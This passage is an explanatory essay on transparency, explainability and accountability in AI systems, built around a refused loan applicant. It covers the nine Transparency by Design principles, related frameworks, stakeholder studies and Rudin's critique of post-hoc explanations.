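# Transparency by design for AI systems, and what transparency means for different stakeholders

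## What transparency, explainability and accountability mean

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the availability of information about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, that lets someone else understand, check or challenge what the system does. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a study of 84 sets of ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle. The European Union also included it in the AI Act, its law on AI systems, adopted in 2024. In Recital 27 of the Act, as quoted in the legal commentary *Transparency Obligations*, transparency covers several duties. Developers should make it possible to trace and explain what a system does. People should know when they are dealing with a machine. Organisations that use a system should learn its capabilities and limits, and the people it affects should learn their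 rights.

A company could carry out any one of these duties, neglect the others, and still call itself transparent. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists transparency among AI's "suitcase words", words with so many meanings that researchers, companies and regulators misunderstand each other when they use them.

A refused loan shows how most of those meanings differ. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for credit. She enters her income, debts and employment on a form, and the bank adds her repayment record. A software firm has built a model from the histories of past borrowers, and the model uses her information to calculate a score. The bank turns down anyone whose score falls below a cut-off, and a week later it writes to refuse her. She wants to know why, and whether somebody made a mistake.

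### Why a trained model can be opaque

Older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. With machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match past cases (here, the records of who repaid and who did not), and those numbers then serve as the rule. The applicant knows roughly what went in and exactly what came out, but not what happened in between, which is the "black box". Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that people fail to distinguish three causes of this opacity. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains each one.

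Secrecy is the simplest sort of opacity. A software firm guards its model because a competitor could copy it, and a bank fears that applicants who knew its rule would manipulate their figures to pass. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) points out that in some cases people do not even know that an automated decision has taken place. Because people create this sort of opacity, they can undo it. Legislators can weaken trade secret protection, or appoint auditors to examine systems on the public's behalf, much as regulators do with medicines.

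Readers' lack of technical skill is another barrier to transparency. If the bank published its source code, most applicants could not understand it. No one intends this, and the proposed remedies, such as teaching programming in schools or training journalists to explain code to everyone else, are slow.

The scale and complexity of the model are harder to deal with, because neither law nor education removes them. A simple scorecard adds a fixed number of points for each year in a job and subtracts a fixed number for each missed payment, so anyone can redo the sum. A neural network passes the same facts through layers of arithmetic in which each intermediate number mixes many inputs, so the effect of one missed payment can depend on everything else in the file. Burrell describes models that handle "billions or trillions of data examples" and whose rules change during training. An expert with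 the complete code may therefore be little better able than the applicant to explain the score.

A remedy for one cause can be useless against another. Publishing the code ends the secrecy and leaves the complexity exactly where it was.

Opacity also depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Hayes and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if, given their nature, they could never know them all. By this definition, large trained models are permanently opaque to nearly everyone. Another philosopher, Claus Beisbart, prefers to define opacity by how hard it is to gain knowledge and understanding of something, and adds that what counts as relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry. The applicant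 will never grasp every number in the model, but if she wants to know whether the bank recorded her income correctly, she only needs to see one line from her file.

### Terms that come apart

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs by looking at the model itself. The points scorecard is highly interpretable. *Explainability* is the ability to give a person an understandable account of what a system does or why it produced an output. That account may come from reading the model, or it may be a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method generates once the model exists.

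Writers in the field do not keep to these definitions. Some separate interpretability from explainability and others treat them as one, according to *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods. A draft taxonomy of AI risk from NIST (2021), the US standards agency, used "explainability" for whether people can easily understand a model's operations, which is close to what interpretability means above. Specialists also confuse the terms. In footnotes added after publication, *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) acknowledges that the chapter gave explainability a definition its source had written for interpretability, and that it misreported a well-known taxonomy by Zachary Lipton in which interpretability is the broad concept and transparency is one branch of it.

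Transparency, as defined at the outset, covers much more than the model. Larsson and Heintz mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven matters to address, only one of which concerns algorithms. The others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. Hayes and colleagues give the most exact definition, in which transparency is always of something (X), for an audience (A) and for a purpose (P). It exists when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and sufficient for P. They treat transparency as a state of affairs and openness as an attitude. A leak can therefore make a secretive organisation more transparent without making it more open. An organisation that opens all its files may still not be transparent if they are too disorganised for its audience to understand.

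In practice, the bank can provide almost any of transparency, explainability and accountability without the others. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats them as a sequence in which explainability builds on transparency, and accountability is the ultimate aim of both. That is a reasonable thing to hope for, but it is wrong as a description of how they work.

If a bank scores loan applicants with a one-page points table but keeps the table secret, the model is interpretable, but the applicant learns nothing. If the bank instead uses a neural network and publishes its code, parameters and test results for each group of borrowers, outsiders can check how often the system errs and against whom. That is real transparency, even though nobody can trace how the network turned an applicant's form into her score. In a third case, the bank tells the applicant only that her debts were too high for her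 income, an explanation she cannot verify. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, regard this last situation as a distortion of transparency's original meaning. The software provider shapes what becomes visible and no outsider checks whether the account is accurate, which leaves room for manipulation.

### Accountability and the need for a forum

Accountability is the term people most often confuse with transparency. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance by the public administration professor Mark Bovens, narrows the term to a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, journalist, court, parliament or audit office.

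In practice, an accountability relation has three stages. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and the forum reaches a verdict. The bank's letter to the applicant, even if it gives a reason, reaches only the first stage. The relation is complete if she can take her complaint to an ombudsman who obtains the file, questions the bank and rules on the case.

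Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens sides with those who include them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, not its use, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. However, he prefers the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without formal power to punish, and because a forum may also give rewards.

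Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites because they may give forums the information they need, but no forum necessarily scrutinises what is made public. Accountability requires the forum to have information, but it depends less on wider transparency than people tend to assume. A banking supervisor who questions managers in private and fines the bank has held it to account, even though the public sees nothing. The supervisor does not have to examine the model's workings either, because a comparison of refusal rates between groups may be damning on its own.

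*Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) uses Wikipedia, the standard example of visibility without clear accountability, to question the link between the two. Dozens of people may contribute to an article, increasingly alongside automated programs, and every change appears in a public history with a discussion page beside it. Yet a person or program that inserts something false might never have to justify it or face any consequences. In terms of Bovens's definition, the conduct is fully visible, but the obligation to answer for it is uncertain. The example is limited because Wikipedia's administrators can block accounts, so consequences do sometimes follow. But the public history does not produce them by itself, because someone still has to notice the false edit, care about it and have the power to act.

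Albert Meijer, who also studies public administration, reached a similar conclusion from research on governments. His review chapter, *Transparency* (2014), finds that transparency can contribute to accountability under three conditions: the disclosure must add significantly to the information already available, someone must be able to process it, and exposure must directly or indirectly affect the agency concerned. A bank that publishes a technical file that no one competent reads would not meet these conditions.

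### More than the release of information

Felzmann and colleagues also adopt Meijer's three views of transparency. As a *virtue*, transparency is an organisation's consistent openness about its operations and intentions, which gives a standard for judging the bank's behaviour but does not specify an audience. As a *relation*, it holds between someone who provides information and someone who receives it, so a letter the applicant cannot understand is a failure even if the bank wrote it honestly. As a *system*, it includes the institutions around that exchange, such as the law that obliges the bank to write, the ombudsman who takes complaints and the bank's procedure for correcting a wrong entry. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* similarly distinguishes accountability as a virtue of officials from accountability as a mechanism that binds them.

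Felzmann and colleagues want to combine all three views, which they contrast with a purely informational view that counts only what an organisation releases. One argument for the informational view is that it fits principal–agent theory, the branch of economics about delegating tasks. The principal, who delegates a task, cannot see everything the agent does, and information lets the principal check that the agent is doing what was agreed. Publishing information to everyone also reaches people who lack the bargaining power to demand it themselves. Finally, publication is easy to verify, because an official can check in minutes whether the bank has published a document, whereas finding out whether applicants understood it takes a study.

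Its weakness is that it treats information as a set of neutral facts that only need to be released. Someone chooses what to disclose and how to frame it, and the audience must receive it, interpret it and be able to use it. Otherwise, disclosure can shift responsibility onto the people least equipped to bear it, as has happened with the privacy policies that most internet users ignore. Larsson and Heintz trace part of the appeal of the word "transparency" to the common metaphor of knowing as seeing, which makes a transparent system sound like one that is understood and "black box" sound like ignorance.

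### Before and after, and for whom

The timing of the information also matters. *Prospective* transparency means telling people how a system works in general before it acts on their case. *Retrospective* transparency means telling them afterwards how and why it produced a particular decision. The bank's transparency is prospective if its application form explains that a model will score the applicant and what data it uses, and retrospective if the bank tells her why it rejected her application. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, find both kinds in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The AI Act also contains a prospective duty. Under Recital 72, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, designers of high-risk systems should enable the organisations that deploy them to understand how the systems work before they go on the market.

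Neither form replaces the other. General information will not reveal that the bank mixed up two customers' files. An explanation after the event, according to the 2019 article, does not in itself justify the decision or protect the applicant from its effects. She may learn exactly which inference the bank drew from her shopping habits and still not know whether the bank should have drawn it.

The audience also has to be specified. *Developers*, or *providers* once they put a system on the market, need to see inside it to find and fix errors. *Deployers*, such as the bank, need to know whether it suits their purpose. *Users* operate the system or rely on its output, as a loan officer does, while *affected persons* are those about whom it makes or supports a decision, whether or not they use it themselves. *Regulators* and *auditors* have to test conduct against rules or criteria. *Investors*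 want to judge their risk, and the *public* has an interest in how such systems affect society. These interests can conflict. In a table that the 2019 article adapts from Adrian Weller, the user wants to be able to mount a meaningful challenge to a decision, while the deployer wants the user to feel comfortable with the system and keep using it, so an explanation that serves the deployer well may be a poor one for the user.

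*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who make or advise on policy. The groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, with privacy protection near the top for each. But only 28% of end-users thought current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These figures measure perceptions, and the policymakers were recruited mainly through personal contacts, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The survey also looked at people who choose to use a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about someone in the loan applicant's position, who never sees the system that scores her.

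People who think she deserves better propose different remedies. Supporters of Transparency by Design, a framework of nine principles that Felzmann and colleagues published in 2020, want developers to plan from the start what each audience will need to know. Others say the bank should not use an unreadable model where a readable one would do. A largely legal approach starts from the individual decision and would give her an explanation she can act on or contest. Advocates of documentation want developers to publicly document what data they used, how they tested the model and where it fails. Some propose fitting disclosure to each stakeholder. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), a related formal paper, examines whether a system's structure holds the information that people in each role may demand. Critics such as Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that seeing inside a system amounts to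 understanding it, which strengthens the case for giving access to trained inspectors instead of the public.

Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether information about an AI system helps the people who receive it, for example by letting an applicant refused by a bank understand the decision, catch an error or get a better result next time. If it does not, explanations to individuals are of little use to them. The second is whether disclosure changes what organisations do, for example by leading the bank to repair a faulty model because outsiders can see the fault. If it does not, public documentation loses much of its point. Someone who believes that scrutiny changes what organisations do, but that ordinary recipients cannot provide it, has reason to prioritise transparency to inspectors.

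## The Transparency by Design framework and its nine principles

A bank's ability to explain a decision to a refused applicant depends largely on choices that developers made long before she applied. If nobody recorded which version of the model scored her or which figures it used, the bank cannot reconstruct the decision later. If the bank bought the model under a contract that forbids outside testing, the bank cannot bring in an auditor to test it. These problems are a reason to plan transparency from the start of development and to make the organisation that runs the system responsible for it afterwards. Felzmann and colleagues turned that position into the nine principles of Transparency by Design. Mascharka and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2018 for a neural network with readable intermediate steps.

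### From privacy to transparency

The framework is modelled on Privacy by Design, an approach that Ann Cavoukian, a former information and privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed in the 1990s. Her guide *Privacy by Design* explains its seven principles. An organisation should prevent invasions of privacy instead of repairing the damage afterwards, and its default settings should protect people who do nothing. It should build privacy into the architecture of its systems, secure personal data from collection to destruction, and put users' interests first. Cavoukian also argues that privacy need not reduce security or functionality, and expects a "positive-sum" result in which every legitimate aim gains. The remaining principle is transparency, which means that outsiders should be able to verify independently that the organisation keeps its promises.

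European law already contained a narrower version of the idea. According to the legal analysis *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive mentioned protective measures at the design stage, but mainly for security. In 2016 legislators made design-stage protection a general duty in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and applies both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing itself. The text in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", such as replacing names with codes, and lets the controller take cost, risk and the state of the art into account.

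Felzmann and colleagues describe Article 25 as a duty on system developers, but its text places the duty on controllers. In the loan example, the controller would normally be the bank, even if the software firm did all the designing.

Transparency by Design also draws on value-sensitive design, a method associated with the computer scientist Batya Friedman. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which designers start from stakeholders' values, such as autonomy or safety, and translate them into concrete criteria for which information to give, in what form and when. Users take part throughout. Transparency by Design shares the method's premise that a technology embodies values whether or not its designers intended any, so a team that ignores transparency early on may make it harder to achieve later.

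One lesson of three that Felzmann and colleagues draw from the history of Privacy by Design is that broad principles can become law if they prove useful. They hope that concrete guidance will help transparency do the same. There is reason to doubt that all nine principles could become law. *Regulating Machine Learning by Design* (Almada, 2023) argues that regulation by design suits well-defined problems that designers can express clearly in software code, and that machine learning seldom presents such problems. A legislator could easily require a bank to keep logs, but a duty to answer complaints meaningfully is much harder to write into software. Even for privacy, Felzmann and colleagues say only that the GDPR has closed the gap between principles and business incentives "on paper".

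They also conclude that protecting citizens requires governing the design process, because a technology's design shapes how people use it and how it affects them. The third lesson is that designers should weigh transparency together with other values from the start, rather than adding it at the end as a constraint on a finished product.

Ruohonen (2025), in *“By design” principles considered harmful*, is sceptical of such balancing. He regards most "by design" principles as slogans and points out that they contradict one another. Finland, for example, followed an "open by design" principle and published geolocation data that allegedly included sensitive details of critical infrastructure. A bank that fears manipulation faces a similar conflict over whether to publish its scoring rule. Felzmann and colleagues acknowledge such conflicts with privacy, trade secrets and security, but an engineer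 who has to sacrifice one value for another gets no guidance from a commitment to positive-sum results. Ruohonen suggests that lawmakers apply a proportionality test before they adopt a "by design" principle.

### Designing the system

The framework has three phases, which Felzmann and colleagues adapted from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's work on predictive analytics. Zarsky followed the flow of information: an organisation collects data and assembles datasets, analyses them, and then uses the results. Most people care about how the results are used, although biases tend to enter earlier. The framework's phases instead follow the organisation's work. The organisation designs the system, informs people about data and decisions once the system is in use, and manages transparency over the long run. Each phase contains three principles. Felzmann and colleagues seldom spell out what failing a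 principle would involve, but the loan example suggests a case for each.

Before applying any of the principles, engineers should ask how good the system's evidence is, whether its outcomes are fair and whether anyone can trace its decisions. They may conclude that using a system with untraceable decisions is unjustified in some settings, which is the closest the framework comes to a rule against building a system.

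*Proactivity*, the first principle, means taking technical and organisational measures from the beginning of development. The team must work out how to make the standards behind decisions accessible and understandable to users and regulators. An engineer at the software firm might log each applicant's data, the model version and the cut-off in force that day. The firm fails to meet this principle if it doesn't think about explanations until a complaint arrives, because by then it may have overwritten the records it needs.

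*Integration* extends transparency to the whole decision process. Developers should document their datasets, how they gathered and labelled the data, and the algorithms they used. Because models often infer more than their input data states, developers also have to state which inferences they consider acceptable. If a lender had labelled some past borrowers as defaulters when they had only disputed a bill, even flawless documentation of the code would not reveal this, so documenting only the code would not satisfy the principle.

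The principle of *audience focus* requires developers to consider who will receive the information and how those people will interpret it. The applicant wants to know about her own case, while the public mostly wants to know how the system works in general. A regulator has specialists who can read a technical file. A bank that sends all of them the same leaflet does not meet this principle, even if the leaflet is accurate.

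### Explaining data, criteria and risks

The second phase is about explaining the system in terms that people without technical training can follow. The framework recognizes cases where an exact explanation of a decision is impossible, and the degree of explanation it requires depends on the context and on how serious the consequences are.

The *data processing* principle calls for an understandable outline of what data the system uses, how it uses them, which stages outsiders can inspect and where people exercise discretion. The outline includes human discretion because staff may bring their own biases to selecting training data. Developers need not publish everything. The paper cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that disclosing all of a system's inputs has high costs and low benefits, partly because of their volume. It also cites Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who describe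 systems with properties that a regulator can check without seeing the input data or the code. Such a system would protect both the borrowers' records and the firm's trade secrets.

UK employers' use of automated recruitment tools provides a real example of a transparency failure. *Transparency and safeguards*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, reports no substantial evidence that employers gave candidates meaningful information about the logic of the tools or the likely consequences. The ICO also did not see employers disclose how accurate the tools were. In one case study, a tool compares each CV with the job profile and produces a score that managers use to decide whom to look at first. The employer gives candidates a privacy policy that explains what personal information it processes, why, and what rights they have, but not how the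 tool turns a CV into a score.

Since an explanation does not by itself justify a decision, the framework includes a separate principle on *decision-making standards*. It draws on Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who want organisations to explain why certain data are an acceptable basis for an inference, why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The paper applies this to predictive policing. If a model recommends sending more officers to areas with more drug arrests, its developers have to examine whether the arrests justify this. The justification is weak if the arrests partly reflect where officers were already patrolling. A bank that uses shopping habits in its credit scores also fails this standard if it cannot say why they are a fair reason to refuse credit.

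*Risk disclosure* covers both the risks and the steps taken to reduce them, so that people can judge how much risk remains. Under the framework, organisations should go beyond privacy and discuss discrimination, lasting records that are hard to contest, and the transfer of inferences between organisations. A bank that publishes a thorough privacy assessment but conceals that its model often misjudges self-employed people would not meet this principle.

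### Managing transparency after launch

*Inspectability* requires records from which someone can reconstruct a decision, and a system that qualified outsiders can test. The organisation needs staff who can explain the technical logic to auditors and test altered cases. An auditor might resubmit the applicant's file with smaller debts to see whether the result changes, then try some very unusual files. The framework also recommends that companies give subject-matter experts access for testing and submit their systems to peer review. Even perfect logs are not enough if nobody at the bank can run such tests or the software licence prohibits them.

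*Responsiveness* means that journalists, civil society groups, officials and members of the public can easily ask questions and get serious, timely and individual answers. The authors prefer the phone number or email address of a qualified person to a short list of frequently asked questions or a chatbot. They also want technology companies to stop speaking to reporters only "on background", without being quoted by name. When a query exposes a fault, the organisation must correct it and comply with any sanction. For example, a bank that admits it confused two customers' files must also reverse the refusal that resulted.

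The last principle, *reporting*, calls for organisations to regularly publish aggregate figures on how widely they use a system and how accurate it is. Developers of a criminal risk assessment tool, for example, should report which jurisdictions use it, how many decisions it has made over time and what the outcomes were. Where possible, they should compare its performance with that of other accepted methods. Reports may be yearly or daily, and may be documents, searchable websites or interfaces for downloading raw data. The format has to work, and the paper notes that the interface to Facebook's library of advertisements seemed to work poorly. If a bank reports that it scored 200,000 people, readers can't judge the model's quality without also knowing how many the bank refused and how many accepted borrowers defaulted.

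### The removed post

Felzmann and colleagues use content moderation to distinguish transparency for an individual from transparency about a whole system. Platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X) use automated tools and human workers to remove posts that break their rules. Users often cannot tell why a post was removed or whether a person reviewed it.

Suppose a platform removes a woman's post in which she quotes an insult to criticise it. She needs to know which passage caused the removal, which rule the platform applied and how to have the decision reviewed. If she learns only that she violated "community standards", she cannot tell whether the platform mistook the quotation for her own opinion. She would also benefit from knowing whether software or a person made the decision, because that affects what she should say in an appeal. The framework draws here on research by Nicolas Suzor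 and colleagues, who call for more detailed and individual explanations.

The public needs to know how many decisions a platform makes, how it makes them and under which rules. Suzor and colleagues also want to know who writes the rules, how consistently moderators apply them, how the platform deals with mistakes, and what training and working conditions moderators have. Platforms outsource much of this work, which can be traumatic, to countries such as the Philippines, India and Mexico.

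People need different information to understand a decision about them than to detect a pattern across many decisions. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1% of posts in one language and 5% in another. Even if it sent every affected user a full explanation of her own case, none of them would discover the disparity, which appears only in figures broken down by language. A user also couldn't learn from those figures whether her own post was removed by mistake.

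Under public pressure, some platforms now publish transparency reports, such as Facebook's enforcement reports, which each cover six months. Critics call such reports mostly performative because individual users still do not learn how a decision was made or how to follow it up. Suzor and colleagues call for large-scale outside access to data on individual decisions and close study of the platforms' internal processes.

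The case is a good argument for several of the nine principles, especially audience focus, responsiveness and reporting, but it does not test them. Felzmann and colleagues present it before they introduce the framework, and they do not later assess the platforms' conduct against each principle.

### Who must act, and how anyone would know

The paper calls Transparency by Design a "reflection tool" that connects general ethics guidelines with the technical work on a particular system. It describes the framework as "not a methodology in the narrow sense", because it includes no technical tools. There is a decent argument for not prescribing more detail, since a credit model, a diagnostic tool and a social network need different kinds of disclosure, and a specification detailed enough for one would be wrong for the others. A list of questions can at least stop a team from forgetting something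 it cannot add later.

The framework sets no thresholds, so nobody can tell when an organisation has succeeded. The responsiveness principle requires timely answers but sets no deadline, and the reporting principle doesn't specify what a report must contain. One bank could publish its refusal rates for every group of borrowers while another published only a brochure about its commitment to fairness, and both could claim to have reflected on all nine principles. A regulator that wanted to enforce the framework would have to write the thresholds itself.

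*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* describes an older design process that comes closer to a test, and a trial of it on a commercial fitness coach. Designers first record how experts understand a system, then how its users understand it. The users choose which parts of the experts' understanding matter to them and in how much detail. These choices become the target. After building prototypes, the designers check how closely users' understanding now matches that target. This gives evidence of success or failure, but only for people who use the product, so it leaves out the loan applicant.

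Felzmann and colleagues address the framework primarily to engineers, but some of its duties also require authority that engineers lack. An engineer can log decisions and document data, but usually cannot decide that the company will speak to journalists on the record, pay for a yearly report or refuse a supplier's restrictive licence. Cavoukian, by contrast, begins her first principle with a commitment "at the highest levels" of the organisation. But Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, a survey of people who build AI systems, found that they concentrated on accuracy and debugging and that their leaders rarely made transparency a priority. Felzmann and colleagues acknowledge that organisations may not adopt the framework if their incentives do not favour transparency, and suggest that regulation could then help. If adoption depends on the organisation's incentives, at least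 the last three principles should be addressed to managers.

### How much transparency is enough

The Transparency by Design framework aims for an optimal level of transparency, where the transparency a person or group wants matches what they get, rather than for as much transparency as possible. This idea is adapted from the psychologist Irwin Altman, who argued that people can have too much privacy as well as too little, since someone with too much may end up isolated. It explains why providing more information can backfire, and it allows for people who do not want a statistical explanation with every decision.

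Researchers can also measure transparency, at least for users. In *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach developed one questionnaire for how much transparency users need and another for how much they perceive. They tested both in three studies with 191, 23 and 73 participants. A designer can compare the two scores and address any gap between them.

Matching disclosure to stakeholders' wishes is difficult when those wishes conflict. The principle of audience focus helps when stakeholders want different information. A bank can satisfy both an applicant and a supervisor by giving the applicant the reasons for its decision and the supervisor a technical file. The principle does not help when stakeholders disagree about the same piece of information. The applicant may want to know the exact cut-off score, and the bank may want to keep it from her precisely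 because she is an applicant. No disclosure can satisfy both, and a compromise may satisfy neither. Felzmann and colleagues concede that negotiating an optimum is challenging, but they do not say whose wishes should prevail.

Even people who share an interest in an AI system can want very different amounts of transparency. Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel that included clinicians, software developers, patients, carers and medical students. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept each of five uses of AI. The average rose from roughly 6.5 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for AI that influences treatment. But the standard deviation for individual items was typically two to four points, so a hospital that aimed for the average would give many of these people noticeably more or less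 transparency than they asked for. Each session had only 20 to 29 participants, all volunteers, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

A more serious problem arises when people want too little information. Hein and colleagues warn that users may feel no lack of transparency when they do not understand what a technology is doing. A user who is confident but mistaken could then report a perfect match, and an organisation could reach the optimum by keeping expectations low. The loan applicant, for example, may not know that a model scored her, so she would not want information about it and the bank could satisfy her by staying silent.

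A milder example comes from the Geneva workshops, where only 4% of participants considered information about environmental impact essential, and the later search for practical solutions produced none on that subject. If the hospital only followed its panel's wishes, it would have no reason to publish its energy use, although people outside might reasonably want to know.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, an interview study, proposes a framework that sets transparency in proportion to a system's risk, the information involved and the control patients have. This seems a better starting point than what people want alone. A legislator or regulator could require a minimum that rises with the stakes, and organisations could use people's preferences to decide how much detail to add and how to present it. For the loan applicant, the minimum would have to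 include telling her that a model scored her, since she cannot ask about a model she does not know exists.

### Later frameworks and attempts at use

More recent frameworks specify in more detail who does what, and when. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) lists transparency as one of nine concerns, along with others such as safety, monitoring, accountability and reliability, and sets transparency tasks for each of six phases of a system's life. If the bank followed SMART+, it would begin by listing who needs to see what, and then write requirements for documentation and audit trails into the specification. During development, the team would choose an interpretable type of model and record the reasons for its choices. Before release, testers would check that the documentation was complete and that the model's decisions could be justified. At launch, loan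 officers would learn the system's capabilities and limits. After that, staff would update the documents and log every retraining.

SMART+ addresses some of the weaknesses of the nine principles. It includes a chart of who is responsible for each task, who answers for it and whom to consult or inform. A named quality or validation lead must authorise the test reports. Developers of high-risk systems must apply every element strictly, while most elements are minimal or optional for low-risk systems. This saves effort but makes the initial classification important, because a bank that misclassified its credit model as low-risk could skip most of the transparency work. Kandikatla and Radeljić set no minimum score for explanations and report no trial of the framework.

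*A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* (2022) draws its evidence from two rounds of interviews with nine educators, five specialists in educational technology and four AI practitioners. The researchers added detail to the framework after the first round, and nine participants asked for the final version because they were interested in applying it straight away. This suggests that practitioners found the framework relevant, but interviews about a draft cannot show whether schools that used it became more transparent.

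No one seems to have published a trial of the nine Transparency by Design principles as a set, even though Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 485 citations of the article by Felzmann and colleagues. They called for work with developers, engineers and business practitioners to test the principles in practice. The lack of testing is typical of the field. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review of 28 studies, found persistent weaknesses in benchmarking, stakeholder inclusion and the integration of transparency across a system's life. Two-thirds of the studies referred to legal or ethical frameworks, but few linked their work to specific obligations.

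The nearest thing to a practical trial concerns a related idea. *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (Zieglmeier and Pretschner, 2023) describes a design meant to show employees every use their employer makes of data about them. It has three components, which track each use, store the record securely and display it to the employee. In a first study, small teams of student developers built workplace analytics tools this way. They had to change the tools' architecture but lost no core functions, and they judged the approach technically feasible. In a second study, students used tools of this kind for three months in a setting that resembled a software company. They felt empowered by this visibility and unanimously considered it an improvement for the workplace.

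These results support the claim that developers can build transparency in from the start without seriously impairing the product. They are weaker evidence about real workplaces, where a manager can dismiss an employee who complains. Zieglmeier and Pretschner chose a controlled setting and acknowledge that its artificiality may limit how far the findings apply. They think employees may need a strong works council or a route to redress in addition to transparency, because an employee who sees her manager misuse her data may still be unable to object.

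## Systems built so that their workings can be read

The nine principles mostly allow a bank to use a model that nobody can read, as long as it documents the model and explains the decisions well. Some computer scientists think this is a mistake when the stakes are high. They want the model itself to be readable, because an explanation added later may be false, and the people who rely on it may be unable to tell.

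### Why an added explanation may be false

LIME and SHAP are two well-known post-hoc explanation methods. To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. It might show that the loan applicant's debts counted heavily against her and her years in the job helped a little. SHAP takes the difference between her score and the average score and divides it among her income, debts and other details, using a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as fitting a simple model to a complicated one in a small region around the case.

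The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to relying on separate explanations of black box models for decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those on bail or medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

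Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. It also refuses people with debts between 30% and 40% if they have been in their job for less than two years. A post-hoc method summarises both rules as "the bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income".

| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Decision the summary predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40% | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
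| Debts of 30–40%, under two years in the job | 100 | Refuse | Accept |
| Everyone else | 700 | Accept | Accept |

The summary is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants, but the 100 it gets wrong are all among the 300 people the bank refused, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation. If our applicant's debts are 35% of her income, the summary gives her a limit that she did not exceed. The bank could correct the summary by adding the rule about new jobs, but then it would match the model in every case and the bank would no longer need the model. A real neural network has far more exceptions, so a summary of it would either stay wrong in places or become as hard to read as the network.

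An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a rule that mentions race could predict the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them. The tool might still disadvantage black defendants, but fixing it would require knowing which information produced the difference.

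Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output, but they don't show what the classifier did with those parts. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same.

Rudin's argument does not prove that any particular explanation is wrong. The summary in the loan example is accurate for the 200 people with the largest debts, and LIME is only meant to describe the model near one case. But a refused applicant can't tell whether her explanation is accurate. An auditor can check it by running the model on altered files, so the argument is strongest when the person receiving an explanation has no way to test it.

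### A network whose steps people can view

A points table for loans is easy to read, but a readable system for images is harder to build. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) attempted this in *Transparency by Design* with a network that answers questions about pictures. They tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

One sample question is "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" A language component splits the question into a sequence of sub-tasks, and the system assigns each to a module, a small neural network trained for one operation. The first module finds the large objects, the second narrows these to the metal ones, and the third picks out the sphere. Another module selects the area to the sphere's right, and the next finds the cube there. A "query" module then extracts the cube's colour, and a final classifier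 turns the result into a word.

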